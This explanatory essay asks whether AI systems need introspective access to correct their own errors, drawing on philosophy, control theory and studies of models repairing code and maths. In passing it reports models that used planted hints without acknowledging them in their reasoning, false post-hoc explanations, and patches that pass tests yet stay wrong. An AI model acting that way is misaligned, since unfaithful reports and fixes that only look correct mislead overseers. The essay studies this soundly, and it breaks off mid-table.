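# Is introspective access necessary for an AI system to correct its own errors?

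## What the question asks, and what would answer it

Self-correction means that an AI system replaces its own wrong output with a better one, whatever prompted the change. Introspective access means that a system can accurately judge its own internal states or processes, in a way that depends on those states or processes. People often give false accounts of why they acted and still fix their mistakes when they see the results, which is some reason to doubt that self-correction requires introspective access. If it does, a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will be bad at correcting its errors if it misreports its own workings. If it doesn't, engineers can make progress on one problem without solving the other.

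Suppose a model writes a short program to count the days between two dates. In a test using 28 February and 1 March 2024, the program returns 1 instead of 2. The model receives the error message and writes that it forgot to count the final day. That explanation is false. The program gave February 28 days in every year, and 2024 was a leap year. The model's next version replaces the hand-written arithmetic with a call to the programming language's standard date library, and it passes the test.

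The correction apparently didn't require introspection. The test showed that the output was wrong, and the rewrite removed the faulty line along with everything around it, so the false diagnosis did no harm.

The example is invented, but similar cases are common. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on repairing 832 real bugs from Java projects. In one version of the task, the models also had to write extra tests that would expose the bug. Depending on the model, 45.7% to 67.7% of the extra tests that came with passing repairs were invalid, meaning that they failed to expose the bug or contradicted the developers' own fix. These results match the invented example only partly, because people had written the buggy code and because a test is a claim about a program, not about the model's own processing.

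### How a model produces an answer, and an explanation of it

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) refers to billions of computations for every word, and describes the strategies they encode as inscrutable even to the model's developers.

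Many models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought. The chain of thought is output like any other. It can help the model, because each later token depends on it, but it is not a record of the model's activations.

The same applies to explanations after the fact. When a user asks why the model gave an answer, the question becomes more text to continue, and the model generates the explanation token by token, as it did the answer, without a log of the earlier computation to consult. The explanation can still be true. The model can draw on activations from earlier in the text as it writes, so the original computation could inform the explanation. Whether it does is a question for experiment.

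An explanation or chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and many are not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. A self-report is whatever a person or model says about its own states, reasons or confidence, true or not. A confabulation is a sincere but false account of one's own reasons, given without intent to deceive. Psychologists have studied confabulation at length in people, and "sincere" is a slightly awkward word for a language model. The idea is still useful for models because a fluent, plausible and well-meant explanation can have nothing to do with the actual cause.

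### Steps and kinds of self-correction

Correction involves three steps: detection (noticing that something is wrong), location (finding where), and repair (producing something better). A system can be good at one and poor at another. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 grade-school mathematics problems each. For each wrong answer, Li asked the model to judge whether the solution was correct and, in a separate request, to check the solution and fix any errors. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of its 168 wrong answers and repaired 45. Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 15 of its 148 but repaired 43, so at least 28 of its repairs were to answers it had not flagged as wrong. Li suggests that some models correct errors by accident, by solving the problem again.

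Li made the requests only about answers already known to be wrong, so those numbers leave out any right answers that the same request would have changed to wrong ones.

Intrinsic self-correction uses no new information from outside the system. External feedback is outside information about the system's output, such as a failed test, an error message from a proof checker or a person's verdict. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, classes experiments as unrealistic if they use the correct answers, which no deployed system would have. Experimenters can supply such information without noticing. If a script asks for a second attempt only when the first was wrong, the request reveals the error to the model, so the correction depends on an outside check even though it looks intrinsic.

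Intrinsic self-correction need not involve introspection. A model that finds a dropped minus sign by rereading its own proof has used only the text, which is equally available to any other reader.

### Three meanings of introspective access

On the most demanding reading, introspective access requires an accurate account of how the model arrived at its answer. In the dates example, the model would have to correctly identify what in its processing led it to give February a fixed 28 days. Neither the failed test nor the program shows this.

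On a weaker reading, introspective access requires only that the system can sense and report that its answer is wrong. Someone adding up a restaurant bill can feel that the total is off without knowing which figure they misread. A model with this kind of access would generally state lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

An internal error signal is weaker still. An error signal is any state, inside or outside the system, that differs reliably between right and wrong outputs. An internal one is in the model's activations and need not affect anything the model writes about itself. Researchers look for such signals with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from the activations. They often score the result by AUROC, the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no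 better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Many writers would not call an internal error signal introspection. Zakharova objects in *Missing the Subject* that self-monitoring is everywhere in complex systems. The immune system regulates itself without introspection, as does a network of household thermostats that compare readings and adjust the heating. If self-monitoring is enough for introspection, the word no longer refers to anything distinctive.

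In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions on a model's description of its own state. The description must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. That influence must be internal, rather than passing through text the model has already written. Finally, the description must derive from a representation of being in that state, which is the hardest condition to check. Lindsey gives the example of an experimenter stimulating a model's neurons to make it more likely to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model may answer "love" only because the stimulation directly produced that word, without the model first representing the stimulation's effect on its state. An internal error signal could cause a correction in the same way, by making a different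 answer more likely without the model representing that it had been wrong.

Researchers disagree about how strict a definition of introspection should be. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. Their test case is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that this definition would count someone as introspecting if they read a thermometer to answer a question about their internal state. They require privileged access, meaning that the process must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. The temperature case fails that requirement.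 *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the real setting, and that a different model given the same prompt and text guesses the temperature equally well.

The philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, whom Zakharova criticises, take the broadest view. They define introspection as any process by which a system represents its current mental states so that it can use the information to control its behaviour. An internal error signal that guides correction might well qualify, if one grants that the state it tracks is a mental one. Under that definition, a system that corrects itself from the inside is introspecting almost automatically, so the question is answered without an experiment. Under Lindsey's definition, the same system may not be introspecting. It is safer to ask separately whether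 correction requires an accurate account, a reportable sense of error or an internal signal, and to leave open which of these counts as introspection.

### Information contained, used and available

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) argues that a system should not always defer to its own negative self-assessment, and draws a further distinction that helps sort the evidence.

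- A system *contains* information if someone who examined its internal states could recover it. A person's red blood cells carry a record of their average blood sugar over the past few months. A laboratory can read it, but the person does nothing with it.
- A system *uses* information if it shapes what the system concludes or does. A passenger standing on a bus shifts their weight as it brakes, in response to signals from the inner ear, and could not say how far they had tilted.
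- Information is *available to self-assessment* if it shapes the system's judgments about whether its own conclusions are justified. A traveller who has the nagging thought that they may not have locked the front door, and admits as much, has information of this kind.

Researchers need different experiments to show that a model contains information, that it uses the information, and that the information is available for it to report. A successful probe shows only that the model contains the information. To show use, researchers have to intervene, for example by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. Lindsey's concept injection experiments steer the model and then ask what it notices. Self-reports show that the information is available, provided the reports change when the internal state does.

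To correct an error from the inside, a model has to use its internal error signal, not merely contain it. For the model to report a sense of error, the signal must also be available for report, and an accurate account requires much more than one signal to be available. Much of the disagreement about whether models "know" when they are wrong comes from treating evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

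### What a counterexample would have to show

To say that introspective access is necessary is to say that no AI system can correct its own errors without it, so a single clear case of correction without access would refute the claim. Such a case would leave open whether access helps, and whether a system needs it when there is no outside check.

Some evidence suggests that correct diagnosis and successful repair go together. When Cai and colleagues asked GPT-5 to name the tests that a bug would break, it averaged 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1 for bugs that it repaired well enough to pass the tests, and 0.214 for the others. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of program repair, attributes about 44% of failed repairs to a wrong diagnosis of the bug. Another 20% failed because the fix required information that the model could neither see nor deduce from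 the error, and better self-knowledge would not have supplied it. These findings concern understanding of code, so they bear on introspection only by analogy. Some bugs may also be easier both to diagnose and to repair, so the correlation need not mean that one helps the other.

A clean case has to meet three conditions. The first is that the correction must be real, which passing the available tests does not prove. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Java method that could return an empty reference when its text sat in a single segment. The explanation from one repair system, ThinkRepair, wrongly identified returning the segment at all as the mistake. Its patch passed every available test but was still incorrect. Another system identified the missing check for an empty reference and fixed the bug. Had the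 ThinkRepair patch been counted as a success, it would have looked like a clear example of correction without understanding. Such cases are not rare. Cai and colleagues inspected 812 repairs by hand and found faults in 72.7%, including some patches that had passed all the tests.

Access must also have been absent or false, in whichever sense is at issue. A false explanation rules out an accurate account on that occasion, but the model that wrote about a forgotten final day might still have rated its program as doubtful if someone had asked before the test ran. A model's silence is weak evidence that it lacked access, because it may not volunteer what nobody asks about. Showing that no internal error signal exists is even harder, since a probe that finds nothing may have been applied to the wrong layer. Interventions give stronger evidence. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*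 (2026) keeps the visible text fixed, changes the hidden states, and checks whether the reports change with them. Agolli proposes a two-way version for self-assessment. The first part changes the internal signal and checks whether this affects the model's decision to keep or drop its conclusion but not its self-assessment. The second part holds the signal fixed, changes the outside evidence about the model's reliability, and checks whether the self-assessment changes but the decision does not.

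Finally, the experimenter must know where the error signal came from. It could be a test, a leaked hint that the first answer was wrong, the model's own text on rereading, or something in the activations that never reached the text. In the dates example it was the test, so a real case of that kind would show that a model can correct an error without an accurate account of its own processing when something outside the model detects the error. It would not show whether a model needs such an account to find the missing leap day without a test.

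## Philosophical arguments for and against

In the dates example, a failed test revealed the error. Without a test, the model would have to find the error by reviewing its own conclusions, and some philosophers hold that nobody can do this rationally without knowing what their conclusions are. They were writing about people's beliefs, but their arguments are probably the strongest case that correction requires self-knowledge.

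### Shoemaker on self-blindness

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued against the view that introspection is an inner sense. If it were, he reasoned, a person could lack it, as a blind person lacks sight. He called this condition self-blindness. In his definition, given in *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004), a self-blind person has the concept of belief but no introspective access to their own beliefs. They could still find out what they believe by watching what they do, as an outsider would. Shoemaker argued that no rational person could be self-blind.

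One of his arguments is about correction. MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), a set of seminar notes, lays it out as follows:

1. A creature with normal human rationality revises its attitudes in response to new experiences, in a way that makes them more consistent and coherent.
2. Removing inconsistencies in a rational way requires knowledge of one's own attitudes.
3. So a rational creature cannot be self-blind.

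The argument depends mainly on premise 2. Suppose Ana believes that her train is running, and that if it is running it will be on the departures board. She looks at the board and the train isn't there. The three propositions cannot all be true, but Shoemaker thinks that to see she has a problem, Ana must also be aware that she believes all three, or at least that she has some reason to believe them. There are endless inconsistent sets of propositions, and most trouble nobody because nobody believes every member. Shoemaker adds that someone who noticed the inconsistency but had no idea what they believed would have to conclude that the facts contradicted each other.

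Fricke (2018), in *Reasoning and Self-Knowledge*, denies premise 2. The inconsistency is a problem for Ana only if she believes the three propositions, but it doesn't follow that she must know she believes them to see the problem. Similarly, a figure is a circle only if all its points are the same distance from the centre, but someone who doesn't know this can still recognise a circle by comparing it with another one. Ana needs to see that there are good reasons to accept each proposition and that they can't all be true. Both are facts about trains and evidence, and seeing them is enough for her to realise she should look further.

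Fricke's everyday cases are more convincing. Someone opens the drawer where they thought the key was, sees that it isn't there, and loses the old belief. They may then reflect that they had been wrong, but they have already corrected the error. A dog that hears the food bag rustle and then gets no food presumably doesn't decide that the facts are inconsistent, and it can change its expectations without knowing that it has any.

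Shoemaker conceded that some rational revision may be automatic, but insisted that in other cases the thinker has to investigate, by running experiments or collecting data, and that this requires self-knowledge. Fricke's partial answer is that a person can ask "Is the key really in the drawer?" and go to look, and that question is about the key. Scientists do keep track of what they know and what they merely suspect, but largely in notes and publications that anyone can read. Similarly, a language model may need to see its earlier conclusions to check them against each other, but it can get them by rereading its chain of thought.

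In *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, Kind (2003) makes the related objection that Shoemaker conflates self-knowledge with introspective awareness. In another argument, Shoemaker imagines George, a rational man who can attribute beliefs to himself only on the kind of evidence that other people have. Nothing George said or did would reveal this, so Shoemaker thinks it absurd to call him self-blind. The MIT notes suggest instead that if George does as well as everyone else on public evidence, perhaps nobody needs a special inner route to self-knowledge. So even if a rational thinker must know its own beliefs, it may not have to know them by introspection.

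Shoemaker's positive view makes his argument even less useful as a guide to building machines. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Self-Knowledge* explains, he held that for a rational thinker with the right concepts, believing something partly consists in believing that one believes it. If he was right, self-knowledge would accompany every rational correction but would not be a step in making it.

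### Burge on critical reasoning

Tyler Burge makes a narrower claim, about critical reasoning, which he defines as reasoning guided by an "appreciation, use, and assessment of reasons and reasoning as such" (quoted in *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*). A chess player reasons when she sees a threat and moves her king, and she reasons critically if she also asks whether her grounds for fearing the threat are good.

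According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge argues that rational agents are obliged to try to satisfy certain norms, for example that their beliefs should fit the evidence and be consistent with one another. To satisfy those norms, they must rely on judgments about which beliefs they have. They are therefore entitled to rely on those judgments, and Burge thinks this entitlement explains what is special about self-knowledge.

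Given Burge's definition, it is hard to deny that critical reasoning requires some self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* remarks that evaluating one's thoughts without knowing what they are seems absurd. A critic can more easily attack the second step. People can satisfy a norm without checking whether they do, much as they can speak grammatically without reviewing their grammar. The person at the drawer ends up with consistent beliefs without ever examining them. A critic can also accept the whole argument and deny that correction requires critical reasoning.

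Burge also holds that the relation between the reviewing and the reviewed point of view must have "normative directness", as Sorgiovanni calls it in *The Agential Point of View*. Roughly, someone who judges that their own belief is unsupported thereby has a reason to change it, whereas judging a neighbour's belief unsupported doesn't give the neighbour a reason as immediately.

### Kornblith's objections

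In *On Reflection* (2012), Hilary Kornblith argues that philosophers have greatly overrated reflection, by which he means thinking about one's own mental states from the first-person point of view. In *Reflection On*, Smithies sets out Kornblith's objections and answers some of them.

Kornblith distinguishes being sensitive to reasons from thinking of them as reasons. Piping plovers feign a broken wing, chimpanzees fish for termites, and three-year-olds can talk but still fail the false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that someone can believe something untrue. Kornblith argues, and Smithies agrees, that they all combine information in a way that shows sensitivity to reasons, without thinking about their own thinking. Melis and Blakey likewise argue that rationality is rooted in what thinkers do without reflecting.

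A creature that is self-blind in Shoemaker's sense must have the concept of belief. These animals lack it, so they are not a counterexample to his conclusion. They do count against premise 2 if their way of removing inconsistencies is rational. A defender of Shoemaker could reply that rationality requires more than this. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Kornblith among others, notes that if the standard of rationality is high enough to guarantee self-knowledge, ordinary people may not meet it. Premise 1 would then be in doubt.

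Kornblith also raises a regress argument. If a belief were justified only when reflection had approved it, the reflective judgment would itself need approval, and so on without end. He is arguing against a theory of justification, but a similar problem arises for correction. If a system could correct an error only by using an accurate judgment about itself, it would need a further accurate self-judgment to correct a mistaken one. Unless its self-judgments are never wrong, it must at some point correct an error without using a self-judgment.

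He also objects that reflection often produces false explanations. In one well-known study, people choosing between identical pairs of socks favoured the pair on the right, then explained their choice by differences in texture or colour that didn't exist. In the later *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, he calls reflection a "mixed bag" that sometimes improves a belief and sometimes makes it worse. This is mainly a problem for Burge. It doesn't challenge his definition of critical reasoning, but it casts doubt on whether reviewing their reasons brings people closer to meeting the norms.

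Smithies replies that the evidence is not all negative, since people did better at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when they had to state a reason for each move. This is weaker support than it looks, because stating a reason may help by making people think harder about the discs rather than about themselves. His reply about the socks is better. Reflection could not have revealed the bias towards the right, but it could have shown the choosers that they had no reason to think the right-hand pair was different. They could have corrected that belief without knowing what had caused it.

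### Knowing what one believes, and knowing why

Shoemaker's argument requires knowledge of what one believes. Ana has to know that she expects the train to run, but it doesn't matter whether she got the idea from a timetable or a friend. Burge's argument requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* points out that one must know which thoughts are serving as one's reasons in order to evaluate them. The judgment "I am now thinking that water is wet" is true whenever someone makes it, but it carries no information about the thinker's grounds.

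Confabulation is therefore a much bigger problem for Burge's argument than for Shoemaker's. The people in the sock study knew which pair they had chosen and, presumably, that they thought it was better, but they were wrong about why.

Knowing why one holds a belief matters most when the evidence of error concerns the belief's source. Suppose Ana believes her train is running because a friend told her, and then learns that the friend was reading last year's timetable. If she remembers that her friend told her, she will start to doubt that the train is running. If she wrongly thinks she saw it on the station's website, she won't realize that the news matters. In either case, she could have corrected her mistake by checking the departures board. A language model can usually read in the text what it concluded, but it may find nothing there about why. This gap shouldn't matter much when a test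 contradicts the conclusion, but it could matter a good deal when a warning concerns only how the model reached it.

### Correcting an error and changing an output

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as correcting an error. Shoemaker and Burge mean recognising that a belief is mistaken and revising it for that reason. Shoemaker objected to picturing deliberation as a battle between competing beliefs, because that makes it something that happens in a person and not something the person does. Fricke is not convinced that the picture is wrong, because people can choose what to attend to but don't seem to choose the moment of insight that changes their minds.

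Smithies accepts that animals can have justified beliefs without reflection, but thinks that only a creature capable of reflection can be responsible for its beliefs. When a dog destroys someone's flowers, the dog's owner is to blame. On this view, a machine might be good at fixing its errors without reflection but still not be responsible for them.

If self-correction means only replacing a wrong output with a better one, neither Shoemaker nor Burge shows that it requires introspective access. At most they show that a system without self-knowledge doesn't correct itself in the way a critical reasoner does. The dispute isn't only about definitions, though. A system that changed its answers at random would sometimes improve them, but nobody would say that it could correct its errors, because its changes wouldn't depend on whether the answers were wrong. An error signal can make the changes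 depend on this without the system having any thoughts about itself. Similarly, a person who looks for a key in a drawer and finds it empty can stop believing the key is there without thinking about their own beliefs.

Some errors give no obvious sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone points out that the doctor hasn't slept for 36 hours. The patient's symptoms haven't changed. The warning bears on the diagnosis only because a sleep-deprived person made it, so the doctor has to apply the warning to their own reasoning. A rational doctor would feel some pressure to become less confident and check the diagnosis again. Designers might want to build a stronger version of this into machines and have them give up any conclusion they judge to be unjustified.

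### When obeying a self-assessment makes things worse

Agolli argues that this rule can make an AI agent worse at separating good reasoning from bad. In the central example, an agent inspects a software library and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but doesn't identify a specific error. The warning is wrong in this case. The agent's self-assessment component nevertheless rates the conclusion as unjustified, while the agent continues to believe it. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that one is not justified in believing it.

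Under a veto, the agent would withdraw every conclusion that fails its self-assessment, which would end the conflict. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality demands this. Some hold that the warning removes the justification for the belief, others that the agent should drop the mistaken self-assessment, and others that it may keep both. The best defence of the veto avoids this dispute by pointing out that an agent that can't tell good warnings from misleading ones must either heed them all or ignore them all, and does better to heed them when most are right. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio explains that people are normally in this position because, to resist only the misleading warnings, they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect.

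Agolli replies that this assumes an agent's self-assessment can draw on all of its sensitivity to error. But in a machine, the process that keeps or drops conclusions might use an internal error signal that the self-assessment could not access. The self-assessment might also have no record of how well that process had done in the past. Agolli calls such an agent dissociated, and cites probe and confidence studies of language models as a reason to take this possibility seriously.

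The worked example has 1,000 cases in which the agent has reached a conclusion and then received a warning that its reasoning was unsound. The warning is right in 900 cases and wrong in the other 100. The agent gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses a point for keeping an unsound one, and scores nothing for giving up either kind.

- If it gives up every conclusion, it scores 0.
- If it keeps every conclusion, it scores 100 − 900 = −800.
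- Suppose the internal signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 sound and 45 unsound conclusions and scores +50.

Because unsound cases are nine times as common as sound ones, this works with equal gains and losses only if the signal is more than nine times as likely to appear in a sound case as in an unsound one. Here it is 19 times as likely. A signal present in 80% of sound cases and 10% of unsound ones is only eight times as likely, so an agent that followed it would score 80 − 90 = −10 and would do better to obey every warning.

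Next, Agolli gives the self-assessment some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the disputed step in the reasoning. The cases then divide up like this:

| Internal signal | Check | Sound | Unsound | What the agent does | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
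| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Drops | Approves |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 | Drops | Rejects |

The self-assessment is based only on the check's result. It approves all 60 conclusions with a favourable result, because 40 of them are sound, and rejects the other 940, because only 60 of those are sound. It is therefore right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, having correctly approved 40 and correctly rejected 880.

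A veto nevertheless lowers the agent's score from 50 to 37. Most of the self-assessment's correct verdicts are in the bottom row of the table, where it rejects 836 unsound conclusions that the agent was going to drop anyway. The veto matters only in the 101 cases where the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. The agent keeps conclusions only when the signal is present, and the signal is present for most sound ones, so these cases contain a large share of the self-assessment's mistakes. It is wrong in 57 of them and right in 44, which accounts for the 13-point drop.

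The margin is narrow, and it depends on treating the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. The veto would be the better policy if keeping an unsound conclusion did more than about 1.3 times as much harm as keeping a sound one did good. That is easy to imagine for an agent whose false alarms are very harmful. The more robust lesson is that a self-assessment's overall accuracy doesn't determine whether it should be final.

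The self-assessment in the example is still useful for choosing which conclusions to check. Suppose again that reporting a sound conclusion earns a point and reporting an unsound one loses a point, but that the agent can now give up 0.2 points to verify a conclusion first and withhold it if it is unsound. Reporting all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked earns 57 − 44 = 13 points, while verifying them first earns 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Verifying the 39 kept conclusions that passed the self-assessment would lose more points than it saves, since only one of them is unsound. The agent therefore does best by keeping the disputed conclusions and verifying only those before reporting.

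Training the agent until its conclusions and self-assessments agreed would not be safe either. Agolli contrasts the dissociated agent with an auditing agent that finds the same identifier on two ledger entries and concludes that the company paid one invoice twice. Unrelated entries in that ledger can share an identifier, so the match is no evidence of a double payment. The auditing agent's self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. Both agents' conclusions conflict with their self-assessments, but only the auditing agent should give up its conclusion. Rewarding agreement could teach the auditing agent to drop bad conclusions, or it could teach the agent to approve them in its self-assessments.

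The dissociated agent is a counterexample in principle to the claim that correction needs a reportable sense of error, because it could drop most of its bad conclusions and keep most of its good ones using a signal that it couldn't report. The example doesn't count against introspective access itself. If the agent's self-assessment had access to the signal, the agent would judge the disputed conclusions more likely sound than not, and the conflict would disappear without any change in which conclusions it keeps.

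Agolli says that existing studies don't establish that any current system works this way. They measure whether a model's answers are correct, but the argument needs a signal of whether its reasoning was sound, and unsound reasoning can reach a true conclusion. The studies also don't show that such a signal guides which conclusions a model keeps after a credible warning while remaining unavailable to its self-assessment. A proper test would look only at conclusions that the model was warned about and that its self-assessment rejects, and measure how much more often the signal appears when the reasoning was sound than when it wasn't. With the numbers in the example, it would have to appear more than about 14.7 times as often.

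## Formal models of what error correction requires

Control theory models error correction without referring to beliefs or reasons. A thermostat, for example, needs a sensor that measures the room's temperature, a target temperature, and a switch that turns the heating on and off. The difference between the measured temperature and the target is the error signal, and the heating comes on when the room is too cold. The thermostat does this without a record of why the room got cold or a description of its own wiring.

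*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) applies this scheme to language models. GPT-4 takes the place of the room, a detector that scores each answer for likely errors takes the place of the sensor, and a controller writes repair instructions. On 440 reasoning tasks, most of them with a planted error, the complete system reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 72.4% without the detector and 58.4% with no correction. The detector combined three checks: whether five separate attempts agreed, how confident the model said it was in each step, and whether each step followed from the one before. Removing the self-reports of confidence lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, but it was still about 18 points higher than with no correction.

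### What a good regulator has to model

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove the theorem stated in the title. The theorem appears to require more than a thermostat has. If correcting one's own reasoning is a kind of regulation, a self-correcting system would seem to need a model of its own reasoning.

In their set-up, a system is in one of several states, the regulator makes a response, and the two together determine the outcome. The best regulators are those that make the outcomes vary as little as possible. If a regulator's responses in the same state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another, it could reduce the variation by always producing whichever outcome is more common overall, so it isn't one of the best. All the responses that a best regulator makes in a given state must therefore lead to the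 same outcome. It can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome, which leaves a fixed rule assigning one response to each state.

Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only a rule for what to do in each state of the system. An example is "heating on when the room is cold, off when it is warm", which is a rule about the room.

Critics think that even this overstates the result. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 blog post, points out that a regulator that merely copies the system's state to its output would count as a model of the system, and that the original proof assumes the regulator can see that state perfectly. Conant and Ashby conceded that some equally good regulators are not models, though they called those unnecessarily complex. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

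The blog post also offers a repair, in which a regulator must store a genuine model if it has to decide optimally, receives information in two batches, must store as little as possible between them, and can't know in advance which of many decisions it will face. The model is a set of probabilities for the states of the system the regulator controls.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every regulator, including an animal that regulates its own body temperature. They show that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from what it senses. Even in self-regulation, these beliefs are about the environment. A detective who rules out suspects as clues come in has a meaningful model, but the beliefs may also be trivial. An observer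 can interpret a doorstop as always believing that the door is in an acceptable position, though there is little reason to take that interpretation seriously.

A related result in control theory, the internal model principle, is that a good controller contains a model of whatever generates the signals it is meant to track (Wonham, 2018, *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*). The standard example is a device called an integrator. Suppose an open window drains a steady 2 kilowatts from a room. A heater that supplies 1 kilowatt for each degree below the target will leave the room 2 degrees too cold, because a smaller gap would produce too little heat. Engineers fix this by adding an integrator, which sums the error over time and supplies extra heat in proportion to the total. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and by then the integrator supplies exactly 2 kilowatts.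 The stored total is the internal model of the heat loss through the window.

In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, Sontag finds an integrator in a mathematical description of how the bacterium *E. coli* adapts to a steady concentration of a chemical around it. In Sontag's account of the internal model principle, the part that contains the internal model receives only the error and no other direct information from the rest of the system. This is close to the opposite of introspective access.

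Sontag notes that a system whose output is always zero regulates perfectly and needs no model, so any theorem stating the internal model principle needs extra assumptions. A reader of *The Internal Model Principle: a straightforward explanation* objects that these assumptions amount to the conclusion. According to the reply there, this is about right, but the assumptions are supposed to hold naturally whenever a controller is doing its job.

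A better argument for a self-model draws on Liu and Meng's *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, which treats a language model that revises its own answers as both the controller and the system being controlled. The system that Conant and Ashby's regulator has to model would then be the language model itself. But the theorem requires only that the regulator's response depend on the state that needs correcting. If two quite different lines of processing produce the same program with the same faulty line about February, the same repair fixes both. A regulator that responded differently to the two would be unnecessarily complex in Conant and Ashby's sense.

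The causes of an error matter more for preventing it than for correcting it. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulation that reacts to errors from regulation that reacts to their causes. When icy air blows past a cow, nerves in its skin sense the cold and its temperature rises without falling first. A centre in its brain also generates heat after the blood has cooled, but only as a reserve. Conant and Ashby call reacting to errors "primitive and demonstrably inferior", since it can't start until something has gone wrong. Some causes of a language model's errors are inside the model, so information about its own workings might help it avoid mistakes. A record of its past failures might also help.

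### The arithmetic of repeated revision

A revision can ruin a right answer as well as fix a wrong one. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right to begin with, and suppose that each round of revision keeps a share *k* of the right answers and fixes a share *r* of the wrong ones. Accuracy after one round is

*ak* + (1 − *a*)*r*

Accuracy stops changing when this equals *a*. Collecting the terms gives *a*(1 − *k* + *r*) = *r*, so accuracy settles at

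*r* / (1 − *k* + *r*)

If a system keeps 95% of its correct answers in each round (*k* = 0.95) and corrects 20% of its wrong ones (*r* = 0.20), its accuracy converges to *r* / (1 − *k* + *r*), which is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. A system that starts at 60% keeps 57 percentage points and gains 8 in the first round, reaching 65%. One that starts at 90% keeps 85.5 points and gains 2, so it falls to 87.5%. The distance to 80% shrinks by a quarter in each round because *k* − *r* is 0.75.

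| Rounds of revision | Accuracy from 60% | Accuracy from 90% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 65.0% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 82.4% |
| 10 | 78.9% | 80.6% |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues published this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) and tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo. They measured the two rates from a single revision and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predicted curves fitted well over five rounds, and accuracy settled at the same value when they changed the starting accuracy. They took the definitions of the two rates from *Confidence v.s. Critique*, which also reports that prompting a model to do better on one can make it worse on the other. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) applies the same mathematics to repeated attempts at a single problem.

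Another round of revision raises a system's accuracy only if *r* / (1 − *k*) is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*), so whether it helps depends on its current accuracy, *a*. In the example, revision is four times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to ruin a right one. That is enough at 60% accuracy, where the ratio has to exceed 1.5, but not at 90%, where it has to exceed 9. The same arithmetic determined which conclusions Agolli's agent should keep.

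*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) applies this reasoning to an older result in which GPT-4 revised its answers to 200 school mathematics problems and fell from 191 right to 183. To keep the score from falling, revision would have had to be about 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to ruin a right one. The totals show that GPT-4 ruined at least eight right answers, but not how many of the nine wrong ones it fixed.

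So a system can be good at fixing errors and still lose by trying. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions*, had models revise their answers to 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short texts:

| Model | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers ruined | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
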